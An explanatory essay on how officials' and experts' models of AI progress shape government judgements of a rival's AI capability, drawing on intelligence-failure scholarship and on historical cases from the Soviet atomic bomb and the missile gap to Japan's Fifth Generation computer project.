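# Expert models of foreign AI progress: how they affect government decisions and why governments are surprised

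## What an accurate model of a rival's AI is, and why governments are surprised

Governments watch rival countries' artificial intelligence because some of their own decisions depend partly on how capable they believe a rival to be. These include whether to sell the rival advanced chips, how much to spend on research at home and how closely to guard leading companies' secrets. Spies, government analysts, academics and private research groups supply the evidence. An official who misunderstands the field may have every relevant document and still draw the wrong conclusion, because they mistake what the documents are evidence of.

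The hopeful view, from an essay by Stanford's Hoover Institution on how technology is changing American intelligence, is that "government leaders make better decisions when they have better information." One of the essay's examples is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when photographs from U-2 spy planes gave President Kennedy the time and evidence to get Soviet nuclear weapons out of Cuba without a war. Those photographs were easier to understand than most evidence about AI. Once an interpreter had pointed out the launchers, hardly anyone needed a theory of rocketry to see what they meant. How someone interprets a chip order, a research paper or a test score depends on where they think AI capability comes from.

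### From evidence to decision

A person's model of the field is the set of working beliefs about what produces AI capability that the person uses to turn evidence into a judgement. ("Model" can also mean an AI system.) An analyst uses such a model to produce an assessment, a reasoned judgement about what the rival can do or plans to do. An assessment that reaches decision-makers before the event it concerns is a warning. They interpret it using their own models, weigh it against the drawbacks of each course of action, and decide. The decision therefore depends on at least two models of the field, and the official's can be poor even when the analyst's is excellent. People also tend to interpret new information using the model they already have, and seldom use the information to test that model.

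An accurate model of a rival's AI has to cover compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Compute is the easiest ingredient to count from abroad because it comes in chips that have to be made, shipped and installed. A country's aggregate compute is the total across all its chips, so a country with mediocre chips can still have a lot of compute if it owns many of them. Governments that use export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips or chip-making equipment to a foreign country, against a rival's AI do so in the belief that compute is hard to do without.

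Chip counts don't measure what a lab does with its chips. A better training method can produce the same capability with less compute. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a lab gain some of a competitor's capability without repeating all of the competitor's work.

Analysts can also examine the finished model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a foreign government can test it on its own machines. Outsiders can only guess at the abilities of a model that a company keeps to itself. The tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, and too little effort makes the model look weaker than it is. Analysts use the results to estimate how close a lab is to the frontier (the most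 capable models in existence at a given date) and how large the capability gap is (how far one country's best models trail another's, usually measured in months). Both estimates depend on whether analysts count models that labs have built but not released.

Someone with an accurate model of the field knows roughly, for example, how far good methods can make up for scarce chips and how much distillation might have raised a high benchmark score. This is general knowledge of which evidence goes with which level of capability. Many people outside government have it, and it doesn't require secrets about the rival.

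Officials may instead judge a rival's AI using a model built for an older technology. Cronin's *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020) distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. Closed revolutions produced nuclear weapons, battleships and jet fighters, which were expensive, rare and usually developed through long government programmes, so governments could track who had them. In open revolutions, commercial firms and hobbyists drive the work, and technologies spread as telegraphs and automobiles did. Cronin classes machine learning as open and warns American strategists against relying on twentieth-century frameworks. AI is only partly open, since papers are free to read but advanced chips are expensive and can be counted. Officials trained on missiles and reactors will probably pay most attention to the chips.

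### What makes a surprise strategic

A government can misjudge a rival for years without any event exposing the mistake. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, Hoover, May 2026) reserves the term "strategic technological surprise" for technological developments that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions", reshape a whole strategic field and so call for a major response.

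They count a development as a surprise only if it surprises a decision-maker responsible for the overarching policy it affects. Surprising an engineer is not enough, and a development that an engineer foresaw can still be a surprise if the decision-maker never heard the forecast. They say that R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, shocked the American policy community in 2025 but not most AI researchers.

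Leaders can also be surprised after they have been warned. Langan Riekhof and Lin list several reasons: the warning came too early, the event seemed improbable, more immediate threats held leaders' attention, or cognitive biases got in the way. Some leaders ignored the experts out of hubris or because the possibility didn't fit their agenda. Only some of these reasons involve understanding AI. A minister who fully understands how labs train models may still overlook a warning because they are occupied with a war.

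Under this definition, a surprise is strategic only when it warrants a major response, so policymakers have some discretion over whether a surprise was strategic, as the two of them acknowledge. A government that dismisses a rival's breakthrough may not count as strategically surprised, however wrong its plans were. Counting strategic surprises is therefore a poor way to measure how often officials misjudge a rival. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani objects more generally to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and places them on a spectrum instead. A spectrum suits technology well because an official can foresee that a rival will catch up but get the date wrong by two years.

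### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An outside expert and a government official both think there is a 20% chance that a lab in a rival country is near the frontier, counting only released models. Both already know that the lab owns few chips. The lab then publishes a paper describing how to train a capable model with unusually little compute.

The expert thinks a lab near the frontier would have perhaps a 30% chance of producing such a paper, and a lab well behind only a 5% chance. The paper is therefore six times likelier if the lab is near the frontier. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds:

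new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the lab is near the frontier ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

A 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 6 gives 1.5, which is three to two, or 60%.

The official believes that only huge chip stocks produce frontier models, so to the official a clever paper about saving compute is as likely to come from a weak lab as from a strong one. The ratio is therefore 1, and the official's odds stay at 0.25, or 20%. The official isn't being careless or stubborn, having read the same paper as the expert, started from the same belief about the lab and reasoned by the same rule. A shipping record for a hundred thousand advanced chips would have changed the official's estimate a lot, but fifty papers like this one would leave it at 20%. For the expert, a second paper that is independent of the first and equally strong evidence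 raises the odds to 9, or 90%.

Preparing means a loss of 1 unit whether or not the lab is near the frontier, and it averts all the harm. Being unprepared means a loss of 3 units if the lab is near the frontier and none if it isn't. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 3 times the probability that the lab is near the frontier, so preparing is better whenever that probability exceeds one in three. The expert and the official both act sensibly on their beliefs. The expert, at 60%, expects to lose 1.8 units by waiting and prepares, while the official, at 20%, expects to lose 0.6 and waits.

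Change the stakes and the disagreement stops mattering:

| Cost of preparing | Loss if unprepared | Preparing pays above | Official, at 20% | Expert, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33% | waits | prepares |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | prepares | prepares |
| 1 | 1.5 | 67% | waits | waits |

With a loss of 10, even the official expects waiting to cost 2, and prepares. The expert understands the field better and the government does exactly what it would have done anyway. With preparation at a price of 1, the two choose differently only if the loss lies between about 1.7 and 5. (Real choices are seldom all or nothing. If the government could prepare a little or a lot, the difference between 20% and 60% would show up more often.)

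At 60%, the expert expects the lab to be an also-ran in four cases out of ten. If this lab turns out to be one, the government has spent its 1 unit for nothing and the expert looks foolish, even though the factor of six may have been exactly right. A run of such judgements is therefore better evidence of whether a model of the field is accurate than a single outcome is.

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), Blum and Paté-Cornell apply a much fuller version of this reasoning to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, weighing false alarms against missed attacks. They conclude that people at the time misinterpreted the Japanese fleet's radio silence, which carried considerable information. They also find that the probabilities of different attacks were relatively low, but the consequences were bad enough that the calculation might have helped commanders.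 This resembles the second row of the table, where a modest probability is reason enough to act. Like the efficient-training paper, the radio silence was evidence only for someone with the relevant knowledge, in this case of what a fleet does before an attack.

### Why warning fails

Scholars of intelligence disagree about which step between evidence and decision usually fails, and most of their cases are military. Their answers have different implications for how useful an accurate model of the field is and who needs to have it.

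Pearl Harbor is also where the modern literature starts. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and most of the time Washington could predict both Japan's diplomatic moves and its military deployments. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, reconstructed what information the participants had before the attack and found it scattered among several agencies. Nobody at the centre had put it together. Some signals were missed among others that pointed toward a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some, and security rules kept others from circulating. In the invented case, the paper would be one of several hundred that month and would never reach anyone able to see its importance.

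On this account, an accurate model is nearly necessary for avoiding surprise, because without one nobody can tell the signals from the noise. It is not sufficient, because the evidence may never arrive. The economist Thomas Schelling went further in his foreword to the book and saw the danger more in "a poverty of expectations" than in a lack of skill at reading signals. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces the passage in which he also attributes surprise to contingencies that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, and to people's inability to rise to an occasion until they are sure it is one.

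For AI, secrecy is probably less of a problem and noise more of one. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the hard part is working out which technologies will matter.

Schelling's point about expectations is also central to *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010), which studies two American failures: the slowness to see that the Shah of Iran might fall in 1979, and the belief before the 2003 war that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Jervis found that in both cases, what people saw in the evidence depended heavily on what they expected and needed to see. According to the publisher's page for the book, the inference that Saddam Hussein had such weapons made the most sense given his government's past behaviour. The analysts made real errors, but Jervis thinks correcting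 them would have made the judgements less certain without reversing them.

Jervis separates two meanings of failure that people often confuse: an assessment that later facts contradict, and one that falls short of what good analysts could have done with the information. The best-supported inference can still be false, so analysts can have an accurate model and still be wrong, or be right despite an inaccurate one.

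An official who understands the technology can still misjudge a rival because of prior expectations about it. Suppose the official understands the efficient-training paper as well as the expert does, but started with an estimate of 5% because they were convinced that labs in that country only copy. Multiplying the odds by six raises the official's estimate to about 24%, still below the 33% at which preparing becomes worthwhile.

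Jervis also doubts that better intelligence would have improved policy. In Iran, he argues, outsiders could do little to influence the forces driving events, and the American government was so divided that it might not have agreed on a coherent policy even with forewarning. He thinks that any intelligence faithful to the available information probably would not have changed the decision on Iraq. These are real examples of the table's second and third rows, where a better estimate does not change the choice.

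In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts attributes major intelligence failures primarily to the psychology of the leaders who receive assessments, and much less to analysts who missed relevant data. Authorities, he writes, "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence* quotes his view that collectors of raw information seldom make the crucial mistakes, professional analysts occasionally do, and decision-makers make most of them. In the early 1980s Betts extended the argument to surprise attacks, observing that most major wars since 1939 had begun with one and that the victims usually had substantial evidence beforehand. His *Surprise Attack* argues that such attacks succeed because of political leaders' disbelief rather than a failure to warn.

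If he is right, accurate models among analysts are not sufficient, and the official's own beliefs matter a great deal. An official who took an expert's 60% on faith would make the same decision as one who understood it, but experts disagree, and Betts notes that leaders who are not experts themselves have trouble judging between them. Suppose one adviser puts the lab at 60% and another at 20%. An official who averages the two by credibility will prepare only if the first adviser gets more than a third of the weight, and an official without a model of the field has little except the advisers' reputation and manner to base that weight on.

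A forecaster's reputation is a poor guide after a false alarm. Betts writes that the Israeli command in 1973 thought an Arab attack was more likely in May than in October, when it came. Events in May proved the chief of staff, David Elazar, wrong. He later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and when he was right he could not persuade his colleagues.

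The case against leaders who are supposed to have dismissed clear warnings may be weaker than it looks, because hindsight easily makes a hint look like a warning, as Wohlstetter cautioned about Pearl Harbor. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* draws on work by Borer, Twining and Burkett, who hold that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that presidents pursuing other policies failed to recognise it. In Langan Riekhof and Lin's account of Tet, however, analysts detected a Communist buildup but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday.

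INSS (2024), an Israeli research institute, raised a broader objection, based on its count that strategic surprise at the start of twentieth-century wars succeeded every time. Leaders' biases and open-mindedness varied, as did governments' susceptibility to groupthink, so these differences can't explain an outcome that never varied. The logic holds if the count is right, but such a count leaves out some successful warnings. An attacker who sees the defender preparing may call off the attack, which makes the warning look wrong. The objection is also weaker for technology than for war, because a lab that publishes its methods isn't hiding them, and a ministry that doesn't read the papers can be surprised without anyone deceiving it.

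A better test is to compare failures with successes, as Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, does for military and terrorist attacks in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. He finds that the successes were set apart by precise, tactical-level intelligence and decision-makers willing to listen and act, rather than by more imagination or better analysis. His central cases, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, are Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. The information was available, analysed and presented before both, but commanders were unreceptive to warnings of a carrier air attack until Midway, when Admiral Nimitz was especially receptive. In an interview with START, *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement*, Dahl adds that even great analysis won't convince a decision-maker without solid evidence behind it.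 He gives the example of a warning to the Federal Aviation Administration, before September 2001, that terrorists might hijack airliners and use them as bombs, which came without such evidence and didn't convince officials.

Dahl's findings give the least support to the idea that an accurate model of the field is necessary, because precise enough evidence persuades even people who understand little. Suppose the government obtained the rival lab's unreleased model and watched it match the best systems on benchmarks. The expert and the official might both judge that result fifty times more likely if the lab were near the frontier than if it were not. If each had thought there was a 20% chance that the lab was near the frontier, each would now think it was about 93%, and the official's theory about chip stocks would no longer matter. But such evidence tends to exist only once the rival has built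 the model, and controls on chips or new research programmes take years to have an effect. The expert has an advantage before the evidence is plain to everybody, which is also when Dahl would expect officials to be hardest to persuade.

Leaders may also prefer not to hear the truth. Jervis remarks that those who ask for better intelligence often have political and psychological reasons not to want it. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) describes three ways leaders respond to intelligence estimates: neglect, in which they ignore estimates or pick out the parts that support them; excessive harmony, in which leaders and agencies stop challenging each other; and politicization, in which estimates are manipulated to reflect policy preferences. Rovner argues that leaders manipulate estimates they could ignore because of domestic politics. Leaders who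 have committed themselves to a controversial policy need to win over a sceptical public, and intelligence agencies' endorsement is uniquely persuasive because they control secrets.

On Iraq, his best-known case, Rovner disagrees with Jervis, who examined and rejected the claim that pressure from the Bush administration produced the misleading estimates. As evidence, Rovner describes in FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) how analysts' judgements changed. Until mid-2002 they suspected that Iraq kept some small quantity of weapons and were candid about how little they knew. That October the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. No earlier estimate had gone above 100 tons, and the new ceiling was based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. The public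 version dropped phrases such as "we judge". The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because Rovner accepts that Iraq's past behaviour explains why analysts leaned toward believing in the weapons. But the disappearance of their doubts over one summer, in which they learned little, is much harder to explain that way.

In Rovner's account, an accurate model is not sufficient, because a leader may have one and find it inconvenient. Suppose the expert has fully persuaded the invented official, who now puts the probability at 60%. The official has told the legislature that controls on chip sales are keeping the rival far behind, and preparing openly would mean admitting otherwise. That embarrassment adds 1 to the loss from preparing, bringing it to 2, against a possible loss of 3 from not preparing. Preparing is then worthwhile only above 67%, so the official waits, despite knowing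 as much about the lab as the expert does.

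## Estimates of Soviet and Japanese technology, 1948 to 1993

The American government has declassified many of its Cold War estimates of Soviet technology, so outsiders can compare them with what was true. American fears about Japanese computing in the 1980s were public from the start. Most of the people who made these estimates knew the technology well but misjudged other things, such as how much uranium the Soviet Union had, how many missiles it meant to build, and whether Japan's computers would matter once built.

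### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

On 6 July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, sent President Truman a memorandum titled *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. He gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a first Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. He expected the Soviet Union to have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950.

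The first Soviet nuclear test took place on 29 August 1949, ten months before the earliest estimated date and almost four years before the date estimated as most probable. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the test came at least five years earlier than the estimates, but the memorandum they cite doesn't support that. A few weeks after the test, Hillenkoetter argued that an error of a "few months" was not a surprise. That is fair only if the error is measured from the earliest date.

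Many of the CIA's analysts had come from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). But the Soviet security ministry ran the Soviet bomb programme deep inside the country and let out almost no information about it. The analysts therefore estimated its progress from two things they thought they could measure, Soviet uranium supplies and the time the Americans had needed to build a bomb.

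A reactor turns uranium into plutonium for bombs, so a country's uranium supply limits how many reactors it can run. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least 50% uranium, and a joint trust with Britain took control of foreign sources. Soviet ore was often only 1% or 2% uranium. The CIA used prewar geological surveys to estimate that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve.

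The analysts based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb two years and seven months after that. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. They expected shortages of ore and equipment to delay it further.

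Western governments were also trying to slow the Soviet atomic programme by restricting exports of equipment that might be used to produce uranium. In a report of March 1948, the CIA relied heavily on the assumption that these controls were working. It concluded that Soviet atomic plants were short of equipment, which was a reason to believe that the programme was slow.

There was good evidence against this view. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for separating uranium metal from ore, and no other industry needed so much of it. Shipping manifests later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow. The amount of calcium implied that the Soviets might be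 making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough to use up in under four years all the uranium the CIA thought they had. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme could not be that large. Because they were certain about the ore, they gave little weight to the calcium, just as the invented official who believed only in chip stocks gave little weight to the efficient-training paper. In fact the Soviets had been mining usable ore in the Urals since 1946 at the latest.

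The CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium in July 1948. It also raised the number of bombs it expected the Soviets to have by 1955 and moved the earliest possible date for their first bomb from 1951 to mid-1950, but it still thought 1953 was the most likely year. Until at least 1950, it believed the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. They had in fact gained a good deal, and they also knew for certain that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known in 1942.

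Scientists outside the agency did better with a cruder model. *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* recounts that they had almost unanimously warned that the American monopoly would be short, and that Truman had cited their view that the basic theory was already widely known. Their forecast was right, though giving no date made it a safer one. The CIA's experts understood bombs well but were wrong about one input, and their expertise may have made them too sure of it. Steury suggests that people used to hard scientific data may have distrusted reports from secret sources.

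The government had not relied entirely on the estimate. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had ordered the air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) describes how a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris that month. All 111 of the system's earlier alerts had natural causes. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, three days after CIA analysts had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date. The announcement probably surprised Stalin too, since he didn't know that the Americans could detect a test.

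The end of the US nuclear monopoly was one of the reasons for NSC 68, an interagency report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. At the end of that year the CIA abolished the office responsible for the estimates. The office had also failed to foresee the Korean War.

### Sputnik, 1957

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet satellite, Sputnik, which was launched on 4 October 1957, were much better. In December 1955 the agency judged that the Soviets could put a simple satellite into orbit by 1958. A month later its scientific office thought a launch was possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviets made an all-out effort, and analysts judged in a national estimate of March 1957 that the Soviets could do it that year. They reasoned mainly from the Soviet missile programme, since a rocket that can send a warhead to another continent can also put a small object into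 orbit. The Soviet government had also announced its satellite plan in 1955.

This history comes from *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, and the agency had a reputation to defend. The intelligence historian Vince Houghton is somewhat sceptical of the account for that reason, according to Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017). But Ryan and Keeley also quote a less flattering CIA review from 1958. The reviewers were proud that the Soviets had done what the CIA thought them capable of, but admitted, "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." As late as 30 September 1957, a CIA report left the impression that no launch was imminent.

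Advisers had warned President Eisenhower that launching a satellite second would harm the United States. In 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, one of his special assistants, called the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose", and the National Security Council recorded that the first country to succeed would gain considerable prestige. Eisenhower nevertheless chose the navy's Vanguard project over an army proposal that might have been ready a year sooner because it used an existing rocket. Vanguard was expected to produce better science, and it kept the satellite separate from secret military missiles. Eisenhower also wanted a peaceful satellite to establish that countries could fly over each other in space, which would later make spy satellites easier to justify.

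The people surprised by Sputnik were therefore the public, the press and most of Congress. The CIA had briefed only a few senior members, and one congressman who was probably not among them accused it of being "asleep at the switch". Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He was telling the truth about the technology. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown him that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles, but he wouldn't reveal the photographs, and few people believed him. In November Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised him to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he declined.

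Langan Riekhof and Lin count Sputnik as a strategic surprise because the seemingly backward Soviet Union launched a satellite first. Their own test requires a surprised decision-maker, so the launch itself hardly qualifies, though the reaction to it probably does. Eisenhower understood rocketry better than his critics but was worse at judging the American public, and he had planned on the assumption that it wouldn't matter much who launched first. Houghton suggests that his grasp of the bigger picture may have blinded him to the public relations.

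Eisenhower had to respond anyway, and he did so partly by founding the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA, in 1958. Twenty-five years later, the agency paid for much of the US response to Japan.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Sputnik also raised the question of how soon the Soviet Union would have intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) able to strike American cities. In *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), the CIA judged that the satellite rockets and the missile probably shared their first two stages. But it did not treat the satellites as proof of a working weapon, because guidance good enough to reach orbit might be far too poor to land a warhead within five nautical miles of a target.

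The analysts were less careful about numbers. They expected the first 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, an August 1958 estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, moved the first 10 to 1959 and the 500 to 1961 or 1962. In a footnote, the analysts explained that they had chosen 100 and 500 "arbitrarily" to measure what Soviet industry could produce, not to estimate what Moscow wanted or would have. This distinction was easy to miss. In 1959 the secretary of defense testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

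From February 1960 the estimates counted launchers, because a missile can't be fired without one. This table compares the forecasts with the true figures as analysts reconstructed them in the 1960s. The numbers in it come from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

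| Date of estimate | Whose view | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
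| September 1961 | Majority | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| | True figure | 4 | 91 |

The CIA's August 1960 forecast for the following summer was nearly forty times too high. Thirteen months later, the majority gave a range for mid-1963 that included the actual figure.

The analysts' main error was to assume that Moscow would choose to deploy large numbers of the SS-6, the missile it was testing. The Soviets put it on four launchers and worked on a smaller successor. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed many support facilities, and burned a very cold fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. The assumption was still reasonable, because the tests continued and countries don't usually keep testing a weapon they don't intend to use.

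The analysts had partly foreseen this. In 1958 they considered whether the missile could carry 5,000 pounds, but they reasoned that so large a rocket would be very awkward to handle and concluded that the Soviets had more likely designed it for 2,000. The true payload was about 6,000 pounds, and the Soviets did not deploy the missile widely because it was too awkward to handle.

From 1959, evidence accumulated that the programme was moving more slowly than expected. A panel of outside experts had predicted 20 to 30 further test flights by that July, but there had been only 15 by August. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and no longer a crash effort, but still thought that 400 to 500 missiles might be ready by late 1962. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the known test range.

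The CIA and the Air Force disagreed about why searches had found no Soviet missiles. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, had asked American contractors what deploying missiles involved. Inlow calculated that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, which should have left traces. Air Force intelligence thought the Americans were missing the evidence. This view had some basis, since U-2 planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, but it allowed the Air Force to keep its estimate however many sites turned out to be empty. The Air Force also treated Soviet boasts and aggressive diplomacy as signs of strength. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told the CIA in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the missile programme was practically nonexistent.

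Satellite photographs settled most of the argument. The first usable ones came in August 1960, and those from June and July 1961 showed two identifiable missile complexes. By September the analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. This only partly supports Dahl's finding that precise evidence persuades people, because the Air Force still insisted there were about 50. The Army's and Navy's estimates had been closest all along, though perhaps not because they understood missiles better. Parkinson and Potter observe that the dissents in the 1960 estimate supported each service's short-term interests, and a large Soviet missile force gave the Air Force a good argument for more money.

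The forecasts had affected policy before the September 1961 estimate corrected them. The controversy led directly to the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960, whose main targets included suspected missile complexes. The Soviets shot the plane down and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and the United States stopped flying over the Soviet Union. Senators including John Kennedy had supported the Air Force in its public challenges to Eisenhower's defence policy. In March 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Minuteman missile and the Polaris missile submarine.

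According to Gresham, Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, wanted to match the size of the Soviet force but had to depend on figures from the Air Force general who commanded America's bombers and missiles, and who was pressing for some 10,000 Minutemen. The United States eventually built about a tenth of that number, which was still more than ten times the Soviet launcher count in mid-1963. Some of this buildup would surely have happened without the forecasts, because Sputnik and rivalry between the services also encouraged it. The September estimate did not reverse the buildup, because a better count of the other side's launchers is a weak reason to cancel a missile programme that Congress has already paid for.

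### Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982 to 1993

The closest precedent for today's estimates of foreign AI concerned Japan, an ally, and involved hardly any secrets. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers and founded an institute, ICOT, to run it. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* identifies logical inference from stored knowledge as the central function of future computing, and logic programming as the way to do it.

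In logic programming, a person supplies facts and rules, and the machine finds the steps that the person would have to specify in most other programming. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Harder questions require trying enormous numbers of rules. Many of these attempts don't depend on one another, so a parallel computer with many processors can make them at the same time. ICOT designed a language for this, KL1, and special machines to run it. It was betting that capable AI would come from writing down enough knowledge and reasoning over it fast enough.

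Many leading American researchers thought the same, including Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. His 1983 book with the science writer Pamela McCorduck, *The Fifth Generation*, did more than anything else to make the project famous in America. That July, the computer magazine COMPUTE! (1983) called it "a call to arms" and repeated its claim that Japan had begun a ten-year crash programme. Their piece of the same title in another magazine (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) opens with Sun Tzu on the value of knowledge in war. In *Artificial Intelligence in Japan*, published in a Washington newsletter for executives, Robertson (1984) wrote that Japanese advances rivalled the best work of American and English laboratories.

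Congress also received calmer advice from its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which in 1985 examined American research on AI and other information technologies alongside selected foreign programmes. OTA described the American research system as "remarkably adaptable" and thought important changes might already be under way.

DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. The plan included a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage naval battles. DARPA had other reasons for wanting these systems, but citing Japan was a very useful way to justify the spending. Britain started its Alvey programme and the European Community its ESPRIT programme at about the same time. In their evaluation, *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, the Swedish computer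 scientists Haridi and Sundström think that many research programmes and institutes began as reactions to Japan's ICOT.

The Fifth Generation project, which provoked these reactions, was modest. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives its cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff as around 100 young engineers over ten years. Strategic Computing alone cost more than twice as much. The project's size seems closer to that of a respectable research institute than a crash programme to take over computing.

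ICOT nevertheless did most of what it had promised. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, who had believed in its approach from the beginning, evaluated the institute in June 1992. He found that it had reached its technological goals and shown that logic programming was practical, but had not shown that it was better than the alternatives (Shapiro, 1992). He blamed this partly on the short time left for applications, and more on ICOT having developed them in an artificial setting rather than with people who needed them. He expected the software to fall out of use without the institute's support. ICOT's special machines had also become dated, and another outside evaluator remarks in *Report on ICOT* that interest in processors designed for a single programming language had largely passed.

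Foreigners could have followed most of this as it happened. ICOT published its work, often in English, and welcomed visitors. A group from the University of Waterloo spent two weeks in Japan for the Canadian government in late 1984 (Aleliunas, Burkowski and colleagues, *Fifth Generation Computing*, 1984). The American computer scientist Evan Tick spent a year at ICOT from September 1987 on an American government grant, which he said gave him an "insider's view" (Tick, *ICOT Evaluation Report*, 1992).

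The United States also organized such visits regularly through the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC). JTEC sent panels of about six leading American specialists, all active researchers, to assess Japanese work in their own fields. The panel on expert systems and related technology visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 and published Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues (1993), *Knowledge-based systems in Japan*. The panel's sponsors included DARPA, by then called ARPA again, and its chairman was Feigenbaum, whose book had raised the alarm ten years earlier.

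When he summarised the report in February 1994, he was still impressed by Japan, but now because of how its companies put expert systems to work. One company, Sekisui, estimated that its system saved about $8 million a year. "Companies just do it without endless analysis and discussion," he told an audience in San Francisco, according to the Stanford University News Service. A count of research breakthroughs would miss this strength in everyday industrial use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that analysts overrated Soviet technology because they counted inventions and not their spread.

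Those alarmed in 1983 believed that Japan could carry out its plan and that doing so would put it ahead in AI. They were largely right about the first but wrong about the second, because the most capable systems later came mainly from neural networks, which learn from data, rather than from hand-written rules. Japan's choice of parallel hardware was closer to later practice, since neural networks also run on many processors working at once, though not on machines like ICOT's.

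More intelligence about Japan would not have corrected the second belief. The plans were public, and Feigenbaum was about as expert as anyone an official could have consulted. He had the same model of the field as ICOT, so he thought a rival was making the right bet. The researchers best placed to tell Washington how far ahead Japan was also wanted more money for AI. An official in 1983 could have asked researchers who thought logic was the wrong approach, but they had less prestige then, and there was no obvious reason to consult them.

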